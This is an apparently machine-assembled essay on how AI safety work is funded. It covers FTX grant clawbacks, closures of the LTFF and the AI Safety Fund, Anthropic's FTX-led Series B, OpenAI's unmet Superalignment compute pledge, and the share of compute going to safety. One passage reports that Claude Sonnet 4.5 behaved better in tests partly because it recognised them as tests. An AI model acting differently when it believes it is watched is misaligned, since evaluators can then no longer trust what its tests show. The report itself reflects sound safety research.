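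Habryka considers the law on clawbacks broken. A commenter replied that the charity at least got some research or other charitable work out of the money, while FTX's victims got nothing from it. That is a strong argument for repaying some of it, but the $70 million made much less difference to the creditors than to the charities. Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) reports that the estate raised $884 million by selling two thirds of FTX's shares in Anthropic, and $70 million is about 8% of that. The same commenter suggested making legal protection for large gifts depend more on whether the donor company had a proper audit, which would at least give charities a reason to ask for one.

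The FTX estate's deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* warns that the expiry doesn't protect anyone whom the estate had already sued or who had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Foreign law may allow more time, and one grantee in New Zealand expected to wait six years to be certain. Another recipient waited for the deadline to pass and then donated the whole grant to charities for the world's poorest people. For someone with a one-year grant, the legal uncertainty could easily last longer than the project.

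### Who replaced the money

Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, but its available capital had fallen over the previous year along with the stock market. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments in AI, pandemic preparedness and the growth of effective altruism for about a month. Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises and said it would prevent costly disruptions to the work of its core grantees, but these assurances did not cover projects that only FTX had funded.

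Open Philanthropy then invited applications from affected grantees, including those whose grants had never arrived and those who wanted to set aside money they had received so they could return it. It applied its usual standard, which was about to become stricter, but gave some weight to stability and continuity. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* set a target of six weeks for decisions on non-urgent requests.

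One commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy had considered guaranteeing grantees against clawbacks, and its staff said they didn't expect to. Another commenter pointed out that a guarantee would give an estate more reason to sue and less reason to settle cheaply, because the estate would know that a rich foundation would pay.

It is hard to tell how many projects ended. Open Philanthropy records $753,162 for career transitions among former Future Fund grantees, so at least some of them moved on to other work. This is a single total with no names, and grants to organisations are listed elsewhere. Five months after the call for applications, a reader was still asking whether it had led to any grants.

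The best-known recipients survived. Longview is now one of the larger sources of safety money, and the Center for AI Safety was advising on SFF's grants in 2026. But FTX had given these organisations enough to make them worth pursuing, and they had staff who could look for other donors. Someone who left a job for a $40,000 grant and later returned to it would be much harder to find.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new groups, soon ran short of money itself. It raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 as funding became scarcer, and estimated that 28% of its earlier grants that year would have failed the new standard (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). By July 2023 it had $992,870 in reserve and was giving away about $1 million a month. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. The fund wanted to become more independent,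 and Open Philanthropy helped by offering $2 for every $1 the fund raised from small donors, up to a limit.

### When the donor still has money

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding some causes, although its founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were still very rich. Good Ventures supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, so grantees in those areas could lose their funding even if Open Philanthropy's staff still thought well of them.

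Lightcone Infrastructure may be one example, although the evidence is indirect. Open Philanthropy had been one of its two biggest funders. In late 2024, Lightcone asked the public for about $3 million for the next twelve months in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, citing "a shifting funding landscape". Lightcone also rents out a conference venue, which by its own account earned about $3.2 million in 2025 and cost $3.6 million to run. The venue nearly covered its costs but left nothing for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which still relied mostly on donations.

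A donor can also announce money that never arrives. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund says the money seems not to have materialised and the figure is no longer on the foundation's website. This is one outside observer's account, and some grants may not be public, but a group that hired staff expecting this money would have made a serious mistake.

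The LTFF closed in August 2026, but not because a donor had abandoned it. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The fund's public database shows $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, while the number of grants fell from between 100 and 200 a year to 20. The database is somewhat unreliable for recent grants. For 2026 it shows $0.69 million, while the fund's chart of payments shows $1.52 million.

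Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the closure in *Closing the LTFF* (2026), and said that other managers might disagree with some of his reasons. The managers worked part-time and had other projects that seemed more valuable to them, including Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had just started. Parikh's favourite grants, such as those to individuals, companies and work close to politics, often created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, so he had begun to limit what he would consider. There were also many more funders than in 2017, so closing the fund left a smaller gap.

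The LTFF could close in an orderly way because it still had about $3.7 million. Roughly $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest was to start the Transformative AI Fund. The managers also transferred applications to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' permission. But the Transformative AI Fund had published no grants by 1 November, and it has to build its reputation again. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the group's favourable evaluation of the LTFF can't carry over to a new team, so small donors who follow its advice lost both the fund and a recommendation.

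Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with help from several philanthropists. The fund raised just over $10 million. Its manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was shutting down, and the Forum took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, including ones at Apollo Research and FAR.AI, that shared more than $5 million. The Forum chose them from over 100 proposals and reserved the remaining money for narrow, urgent research. The backers apparently haven't added to the original sum. Manifund lists no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

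### How long a lab can last

Suppose a lab spends $3 million a year and gets 60% of that from one donor. Other donors reliably cover the remaining $1.2 million, and the lab has $1.5 million in the bank. If the main donor leaves:

yearly gap = 60% × $3 million = $1.8 million

monthly gap = $1.8 million ÷ 12 = $150,000

runway = $1.5 million ÷ $150,000 = 10 months

Most funders say they need less than ten months to decide, but the fastest ones tend to make small grants. The Transformative AI Fund aims to answer in six to eight weeks, and the top of its usual range, $150,000, would fund this lab for one more month. A $20,000 rapid grant from BlueDot would last four days. Coefficient can fill the whole gap, sometimes within weeks if its staff are keen. If Coefficient is the donor that left, the lab will probably need several others to replace it.

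SFF sometimes makes grants of this size, but its timetable is risky for a lab in this position. If the donor leaves in May, just after the main round closes, and SFF keeps its 2026 dates, the lab will wait sixteen months for a result, though it might get a small early grant sooner. Deadlines can also slip, as happened in 2026 with Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call. EA Funds points out that people who can't get money in time take safer options, such as a PhD or a secure job, so a grant may arrive too late to keep a team together.

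If the lab wants three months to close properly, with notice for staff and time to write up results, it must keep $450,000 for this and can search for only seven of the ten months before deciding whether to close. It could instead cut spending by a third straight away, which would reduce its yearly gap to $800,000 and make the same reserves last 22.5 months. But most of its spending is probably on salaries, so it would lose a good part of the team.

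If the donor has gone bankrupt, its estate could demand back the $1.8 million the lab received over the past year, which is more than the lab has. If the lab wanted to set this money aside, as some FTX grantees did, it would have nothing left to operate on.

A donor who leaves voluntarily can make a tie-off grant, a final payment that gives a group time to finish its work or look for another donor. In this example, a grant equal to six months of the donor's usual support would be $900,000 and would extend the runway from ten months to sixteen. The four main protections compare as follows.

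| Protection | Donor's wealth vanishes | Donor's priorities change | Intermediary closes | Decision comes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Help, unless an estate claims them | Help | Help | Help |
| Multi-year grant | Unpaid years are lost | Helps until the term ends | Helps if someone takes over the payments | Helps by making renewals less frequent |
| Several donors | Help if their wealth has different origins | Help if different people make the decisions | Help if the others pay by another route | Help if they decide at different times |
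| Tie-off grant | Not possible | Gives time to finish or find a donor | Possible if money remains | Doesn't apply |

When a donor loses its fortune, a multi-year grant is less reliable than full payment in advance or support from several donors. The Future Fund's unpaid promises were of little use once FTX had failed. Full payment in advance avoids that problem but exposes more money to clawback. Having several donors offers better protection if they are independent of each other. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was not independent of Open Philanthropy when it got almost half its money from there.

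For most labs, I'd put reserves first. -->

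## Anthropic's $580 million Series B of 2022

Bankman-Fried's companies also put about $500 million into Anthropic, as an investment rather than a donation. This was most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in its Series B. FTX failed about six months after Anthropic announced the round, and Anthropic kept the money.

### A company with papers and no product

Dario Amodei led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI and left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and a handful of others. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted eleven former OpenAI staff at Anthropic by June 2021. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), the founders planned to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would pressure other companies to follow, and publish most of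 what they learned.

Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A in May 2021. Anthropic (2021) said the money would pay for computing-intensive research, and Dario Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term", with deployment to follow. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invested in the round, told Big Technology that he based his decision on the people because there was no revenue, market or product to judge. He "figured it would be a very interesting research lab".

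When Anthropic announced the Series B on 29 April 2022, it had about 40 staff and no products on sale. It wanted the money for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study and improve the safety of models that take a lot of computing to train. In the announcement, it described its interpretability work first. Its researchers had worked out mathematically how some small language models produce their output, and had begun to find where larger models get their ability to continue a pattern. They had also worked on steerability, which means getting a model to behave as its developers want. They had developed basic methods for making a model helpful and harmless, then improved on them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for better answers.

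The research was meant to produce models that need less correction after training, and tools for looking inside them to check that their safeguards work. Anthropic didn't mention customers or revenue, although Amodei spoke of "usable, integrated AI systems".

### Who invested, and on what terms

Anthropic named six investors in the round, which Bankman-Fried led. The others included Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX. The remaining three had invested in the Series A: Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit later renamed Polaris Ventures; and Jim McClave. Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in the Series A, was not named in the Series B.

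At least five of the six therefore worked for Bankman-Fried's companies or belonged to the small circle that paid for safety research. *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, by the journalist Akshita Singh, describes the early rounds as dominated by individuals, including some from the effective altruism movement, who backed the company for its safety research. These investors probably cared more about the research than a venture capital firm would have. But Anthropic's funding and many safety charities' grants now came from the same few fortunes.

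The $500 million figure for Bankman-Fried's investment comes from court documents that Reuters cited in Dunya News' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*. Most accounts treat FTX and Alameda as one buyer, but Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*, which relies on the *Financial Times*, names Alameda as the buyer. Bankman-Fried owned 90% of Alameda. The court documents date the investment to 2021, so he may well have committed the money months before the round was announced. The $500 million made up 86% of the round and 71% of all the money Anthropic had raised by then.

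Big Technology puts the stake at 13.56%, which is enough to work out roughly what the company was worth:

value after the round = $500M ÷ 0.1356 ≈ $3.69 billion

value before the round = $3.69 billion − $0.58 billion ≈ $3.11 billion

Press reports that give the valuation as $3 billion or about $4 billion are probably rounding these two figures. If every investor paid the same price per share, the round bought just under 16% of the company, and its investors other than FTX and Alameda got about 2%. A year earlier, by Akshita Singh's figures, the Series A had valued Anthropic at $461 million. Anthropic still had no product at the Series B, so the increase reflected what investors expected from the team and its research.

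Bankman-Fried's investment did not give him control of Anthropic. His shares were class B, which carry no votes, CoinDesk (2024) reported when they came up for sale. Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried believed in AI's potential and cared about safety, but that he had seen enough red flags to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. Amodei is the only source for this motive, and he described it three years after the investment, when he had good reason to distance himself from Bankman-Fried.

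### More than donors could have given

The Series B was far larger than anything philanthropists could offer in 2022. Bankman-Fried's companies put about 25 times as much into Anthropic's shares as his Future Fund had granted for AI by mid-June. Even at its 2024 rate of giving to AI safety, Coefficient Giving would have needed about three and a half years to match the round. The $580 million is slightly more than the total in Manifund's table for 2025.

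The donors' wealth explains only part of this. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were all rich enough to give more than they did. But an investor, unlike a donor, can hope to get the money back with a profit. When FTX went bankrupt, it still appeared to count $500 million of Anthropic stock among its assets, according to Semafor's *FTX’s big AI bet could help bail out customers*. A donor could also invest in order to have more to give to charity later, which is a respectable reason to buy shares in a company whose research they would have supported anyway.

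Amodei and his colleagues also had reason to think that grants would never be enough. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled that early training runs had cost about as much as an academic grant. His group expected models to keep improving as the cost rose to $100 million, then $1 billion, then $10 billion. In 2022 no foundation in the field could have paid for one run at the upper end.

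### How people saw the raise in 2022

Anthropic justified taking the money by arguing that some safety problems appear only in large models. It had published an analysis of sudden changes in what models can do as they grow, which it said showed a need to study safety at scale. A group that couldn't train large models would have to study small ones and hope the findings carried over, or ask a competitor for access.

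Hans (2022), in *$580M to Anyone Who Can Understand What Happens Inside Our Favorite AIs?*, went too far in taking the raise as evidence of "clear and present demand" for explanations of how AI systems work. Six investors, most of them already committed to AI safety, had bought shares, but no customer had yet paid for such an explanation. He also wrongly described a public benefit corporation as a company not focused on profitability.

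Hans had a better point when he doubted that Anthropic could catch up with the largest technology companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported that OpenAI was already training models on a Microsoft supercomputer with 10,000 graphics cards. If Anthropic needed models of that size for its safety research, it would have to raise more than $580 million, and the next investors might want something different from the company.

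Neither article questioned where Bankman-Fried's money came from. In April 2022 he was one of the best-known people in cryptocurrency and had promised to give away huge sums. If Amodei already had misgivings about him, they affected the terms of the deal but did not stop it.

### What FTX's bankruptcy changed

After FTX filed for bankruptcy, some people in effective altruism asked whether it controlled Anthropic and who would control the company next. FTX's shares had no voting rights, and its stake of less than 14% would have been too small for control even with them. Anthropic did not owe anyone a refund, so the bankruptcy estate could raise cash from the shares only by selling them to another buyer.

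Safety charities were much more exposed than Anthropic to repayment claims because they had given FTX nothing in exchange for its grants. A bankruptcy estate has a stronger claim to money when the bankrupt company got too little in return. Anthropic had given FTX shares, so the estate's lawyers would have had to show that FTX overpaid for them. The shares rose, and selling them was worth far more to the estate than a lawsuit. The lawyers might have sued if the shares had become nearly worthless.

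FTX's bankers first offered the stake to investors in June 2023. Anthropic was then worth $4.6 billion, and Semafor reported that the bankers expected to raise between $100 million and $1 billion. The attempt failed after months of due diligence, according to CoinDesk. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that a court approved a new sale in February 2024, after the estate reached a compromise with customers who had objected. By then, FTX's stake had fallen to 7.84% because Anthropic had issued many new shares since 2022.

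The estate sold about two thirds of its shares in March 2024 and the rest by June. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* gives the total for March, and DatacenterDynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic* has more detail on the largest purchase. crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* covers the later sale. The rows for other buyers show the totals minus the named buyers' purchases.

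| Sale | Buyer | Shares | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ATIC Third International Investment, owned by the government of Abu Dhabi | 16.7 million | $500M |
| March 2024 | Jane Street, a trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked | 3.3 million | about $100M |
| March 2024 | 22 others, including funds managed by Fidelity | about 9.5 million | about $284M |
| June 2024 | G Squared, a venture capital firm | 4.5 million | about $135M |
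| June 2024 | Others, including more than a dozen funds and investment firms | about 10.5 million | about $317M |
| **Total** | | **about 44.5 million** | **about $1.34 billion** |

The estate sold at about $30 a share both times. Selling 7.84% of the company for $1.34 billion implies a valuation of about $17 billion, close to the $18 billion at which venture investors had recently bought in. The estate received at least $340 million more than its bankers had hoped for in 2023.

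After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the Ukrainian financial site Минфин, in *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), valued the shares FTX's estate had sold at about $43.3 billion, or 32 times what the estate received. Semafor had warned in 2023 that an early sale might become one of history's great missed opportunities, but also that bankruptcy trustees are neither skilled at nor comfortable with betting on a start-up's growth. The estate owed money to customers who had already waited more than a year, so it's hard to blame its managers for not risking the repayment.

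Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic and other start-ups with money missing from FTX customers' accounts, and the rise in Anthropic's shares doesn't excuse that. According to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, Judge Lewis Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins. Dagens PS reports that an appeals court held in June 2026 that he had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, no matter how sure he was that he could repay it. Amodei says that Bankman-Fried's behaviour turned out far worse than he had ever imagined. Stolen money paid for a large part of Anthropic's early work, though the customers recovered more than twice that sum through the shares.

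Anthropic lost its largest backer when FTX collapsed, and a large block of its shares remained unsold for more than a year and a half. The company had some influence over who bought them. CNBC reported that Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds but was open to other sovereign wealth funds, and Abu Dhabi's fund bought more than a third of FTX's stake.

### Papers, Claude and the turn to customers

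Anthropic has never published an account of how it spent the Series B, so its spending can only be inferred from its results, some of which owe as much to the Series A. In September 2022 its researchers published work on superposition, the way a neural network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many of them. This makes single neurons hard to interpret, since one may respond to several unrelated things. In October 2023 they reported a partial remedy, which was to train a second, simpler network to break down the activity of 512 neurons in a tiny language model. It found more than 4,000 patterns, many of which a person could recognise and name.

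Both papers are what the Series B announcement led investors to expect. They also needed very little computing, because they studied models far smaller than any commercial one. Salaries were probably most of their cost. The expensive part of Anthropic's plan was large training runs, which produced Claude, the model it began selling in 2023.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. Anthropic chose to sell mainly to businesses, which could build its models into their own products. Amodei told Big Technology that it did so because useful models could earn a lot of money and demanding customers would push the company to build better ones. He said that raising a model's biochemistry from undergraduate to graduate level might not excite an ordinary chatbot user but would be valuable to a drug company such as Pfizer.

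That reasoning differs from what Anthropic told investors in 2022. It had wanted large models so it could study their safety. Now it also wanted them to be as capable as possible because customers would pay for capability. A more capable model may also be a better subject for safety research, but the company now had a reason to keep building such models even if the research didn't need them.

Amodei had talked about deployment in 2021, so the change was not a complete reversal, but it did surprise at least one early backer. Schmidt recalled that Amodei had promised to lead a very small company, "which he did not", and Schmidt now calls Anthropic a normal company. Anthropic had tried to stay below 150 employees, but it began to grow quickly after it released the Claude chatbot to excellent reviews in July 2023.

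Its investors also changed. The amounts and valuations below are from Akshita Singh, except for the Amazon and Google commitments, which are from the American Bankruptcy Institute.

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A, led by Tallinn | $124M | $461M |
| April 2022 | Series B, led by Bankman-Fried | $580M | $3B |
| May 2023 | Series C, led by Spark Capital | $450M | $4.5B |
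| September 2023 | Amazon | up to $4B | not given |
| October 2023 | Google | up to $2B | not given |
| Late 2023 | Series D, led by Menlo Ventures | over $750M | about $18B |

Spark was the first venture capital firm to lead an Anthropic funding round. When Anthropic announced the deal, it still described its alignment work, but it also promoted a new feature that let customers submit hundreds of pages for Claude to analyse, and promised product improvements. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, joined the board. Bankman-Fried had invested more a year earlier but received no board seat or voting rights.

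Customers were not yet paying for much of the research. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, less than a tenth of what the Series C raised. In 2024 revenue was $386 million and the operating loss was $2.98 billion. Claude made no profit in those years that could fund research, so the products mattered mostly because they attracted further investment.

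### Whether it could have stayed a research lab

The $580 million would have paid for a lot of research if Anthropic had never trained a large model. A generous budget would be $500,000 a year for each employee, plus another $500,000 per employee for computing for experiments. These are invented round numbers, and they exclude any money left from the Series A.

40 people: $580M ÷ $40M a year = 14.5 years

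150 people: $580M ÷ $150M a year ≈ 3.9 years

150 people and a $100M training run each year: $580M ÷ $250M a year ≈ 2.3 years

The $580 million could have funded a lab the size of Anthropic in April 2022 until late 2036, without more investors or any customers. It would have funded a lab of 150 people until early 2026. With one large training run a year, the money would have run out by about August 2024, and a single $1 billion run would have cost more than the round raised.

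Anthropic's later spending is better evidence of its need for money than the timing of its Series C, which it raised only thirteen months after the Series B. Companies often raise money when investors are eager, and investors were very eager to fund AI in the spring of 2023, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was short of cash. At the rate of its 2024 operating loss, $580 million would have lasted 71 days. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, and at that rate the Series B would have covered 29 days. However, much of that money was spent on serving customers and competing for them, which a research lab wouldn't have had to do.

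The $580 million could have funded an interpretability lab for many years, but it was far too little for a company that trains frontier models, which the founders had always intended to do. Big Technology reports that Amodei told investors his team could build cutting-edge models at a tenth of the usual cost.

A smaller lab could have done the superposition work, but it would have needed access from OpenAI or Google to test its methods on the most capable models. If Anthropic was right that some safety problems appear only at scale, that lab might have missed them or found them late. Resolution accepted this trade-off in 2026 when it decided against training large models. It can do so partly because other companies now have powerful models to study. In 2022, only a few companies had comparable models, and they shared little about how they had made them.

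### Why the case is hard to repeat

Selling shares protected Anthropic from the kind of failure that hurt FTX's grantees, but it did not secure the next round of funding, which Anthropic would need soon because it was spending quickly.

The terms were also unusually good for Anthropic. Bankman-Fried paid $500 million for a nonvoting minority stake in a company with no product, at a valuation in the billions. An investor who cared only about returns would probably have asked for more control, as Spark did for a smaller sum. Bankman-Fried believed in AI safety and had access to other people's money, and a sound investor might have refused the same deal. A new safety lab can't count on finding such terms or such an investor.

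Anthropic also benefited from timing. Investors rushed into AI within months of ChatGPT's release, just as Anthropic had lost its main backer and had a model almost ready to sell. If the boom had come two years later, the company might have had to cut its research or sell a large stake cheaply, and FTX's estate might have been left with shares worth less than it had paid. Anthropic's founders had also helped build GPT-3, which made them more credible than nearly anyone else asking for such sums. Safety companies that raised money and then closed, or dropped their research to survive, are much less well known, so Anthropic's success is weak evidence about the odds for others.

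The Series B let Anthropic publish research for about a year without having to sell anything. If it had still had no product in the spring of 2023, it would have needed another investor willing to fund research alone, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had provided most of the Series B money, was awaiting trial.

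## Safety research paid for by a frontier AI company's sales

By 2026 Anthropic's customers were paying it more in a quarter than philanthropists had ever given to AI safety. The customers wanted a model that could write code or read contracts, and almost none were buying safety research. The company's alignment and interpretability teams received some of this money only because executives chose to fund them.

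### How sales become a research budget

A frontier company pools the money from customers and investors. Its executives decide how many people each team may hire, usually in a yearly budget, and how much computing power each team gets. Computing power causes more disagreement than hiring because the company contracts for chips well ahead and can't get many more at short notice. Chips being used for interpretability experiments aren't available to serve customers or train the next model.

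When customers want more computing than the company can supply, the real cost of a safety experiment is the sales it displaces. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion and its spending on computing and infrastructure as about $8.9 billion, or $1.83 of revenue for each dollar spent. The figure for chips that serve customers must be higher, since some of the spending went on research. Using $10 million of computing for safety research may therefore displace more than $18 million of sales.

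The chips could also come from the teams that make models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources in an economic model. Taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capability research delays each new capability, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare but makes customers wait for better models. If customers stand to gain a lot from those models, they lose less by giving up chips now than by waiting. Otherwise, it makes sense to take some chips from capability research as well.

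With Gan's baseline numbers, giving safety research a large early share of customers' chips cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a more optimistic starting estimate. These results depend on how quickly safety research makes models less dangerous, and there is little good data on that. Gan also assumes that a regulator limits how much customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed, whereas inside a company, the executives who divide the chips are also responsible for sales.

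### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose backers had pledged $1 billion. It later said it had received about $130 million in donations. In March 2019 its leaders set up a capped-profit company under the charity's control, saying they would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times what donors had given.

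Some of the new money paid for safety research, and for a while OpenAI made a specific commitment to it. In July 2023 the company announced the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

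That promise would have shrunk as OpenAI grew, because later purchases didn't count. Suppose the team got the full 20% straight away and OpenAI then doubled its computing every year, which is an invented rate:

after one year: 20% ÷ 2 = 10% of all computing

after three years: 20% ÷ 8 = 2.5%

The team apparently never got the 20%. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team's computing power never came close to that level and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. It was also unclear how OpenAI meant to calculate the share. Those sources were anonymous, but Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products",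 and Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

OpenAI disbanded the team that same month, within days of both leaders' resignations and less than a year into its planned four years. Its members joined other groups. OpenAI had not lost funding, and ChatGPT was making it much richer. That growth may have made the team's position worse, because product staff now needed the same chips to serve millions of customers.

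The charity's control of OpenAI hadn't protected the team either. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and TIME describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares got him reinstated in five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, including Sutskever, then left the board.

OpenAI's operating company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, the company's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. That is stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the two. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model because of security concerns, but outsiders can't tell whether the clause influenced that decision.

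### What Anthropic earns and spends

The table shows Anthropic's results from 2023 to 2026. The 2025 figures come from the *Los Angeles Times* article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from IBTimes UK.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Computing and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41M | no figure | no figure |
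| 2024 | $386M | $2.98B | about a third of the 2025 figure |
| 2025 | $4.6B | about $8B | $7.3B |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3B | $0.7B | $8.9B |

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from accounting charges, mostly because the company had become more valuable, which raised the value of the notes that investors could convert into its shares.

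Until very recently, Anthropic's customers did not cover its costs, and investors paid the difference. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts the company as profitable based on its operating income in the second quarter of 2026. By that measure, sales of Claude have been subsidizing safety research for only months.

Customers are a less concentrated source of funding than donors. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither was tied to a long contract. In the first nine months of 2026, five customers supplied a quarter, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. But most of Anthropic's customers want a better model than its rivals sell, so they could leave at the same time if another company got ahead.

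Anthropic has also promised much of its future income to its suppliers. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of about $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at about $67 billion a year. If Anthropic stopped selling new models for safety reasons, it would still owe the money, and its $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover two or three years of those bills.

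In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds among computing, costly staff and safety. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic warned its decisions might go against investors' short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. Anthropic also told investors that competition could pull it away from its mission.

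### What the interpretability team has produced

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved from studying toy models to studying the models the company sells. In May 2024 they extracted millions of patterns from Claude 3 Sonnet, using the method that had found about 4,000 in a tiny model seven months earlier. In March 2025 they traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer, and found that when it writes a rhyming couplet, it picks the rhyme before it writes the line. The papers on this work each had more than 20 authors, a rough guide to the team's size at the time. The prospectus figure of about 5,300 employees is much less useful for this because it includes all staff, from salespeople to chip engineers.

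Anthropic later used these tools to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns linked to suspecting a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that it had behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. This is some of the best evidence that a company can use sales revenue to fund useful safety research. But the work required the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't release, so an independent group could have done it only with Anthropic's permission.

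### What outsiders can see

As far as is publicly known, no independent party has measured what share of any frontier company's spending goes to safety. The companies' own figures are few and hard to compare.

Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much of its computing for AI research goes to safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the share was about 6% in a sample week in July, and 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. It also pointed out, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), that safety research usually needs less computing than training a very large model. The share of researchers working on safety could therefore be well above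 6%.

Even 6% could be a lot of money. If half of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on research (an invented share), the safety part would be:

$8.9B × 50% × 6% ≈ $267M in six months

Coefficient committed $351 million to AI safety in all of 2025. Anthropic chose the week, the categories and the method, and one week can't show a trend.

*How much of AI labs research is safety* looks for a trend in the share of AI companies' publications that are about safety. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to classify each one by its title. Anthropic's safety share fell clearly over time, though the author concedes that the company's product teams may have started to publish more. Counting titles is also weak evidence about budgets, because it gives a short announcement as much weight as a year of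 research.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like the 6%, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want every AI company to publish how it uses its computing and have an independent auditor check the figures. In their example disclosure, 64% of computing goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers and only 4% to research that doesn't advance capabilities. They also want companies to move computing from capability research to serving customers and safety. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

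An auditor would need a definition that companies couldn't easily get around. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company under a cap would have an incentive to call that work safety research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capability work, because wrongly exempting capability work does more damage than wrongly counting safety work as capability work. Anthropic used a similar rule for work split evenly between the two, but no standard yet requires its rivals to do the same.

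### How Google DeepMind's team changed direction

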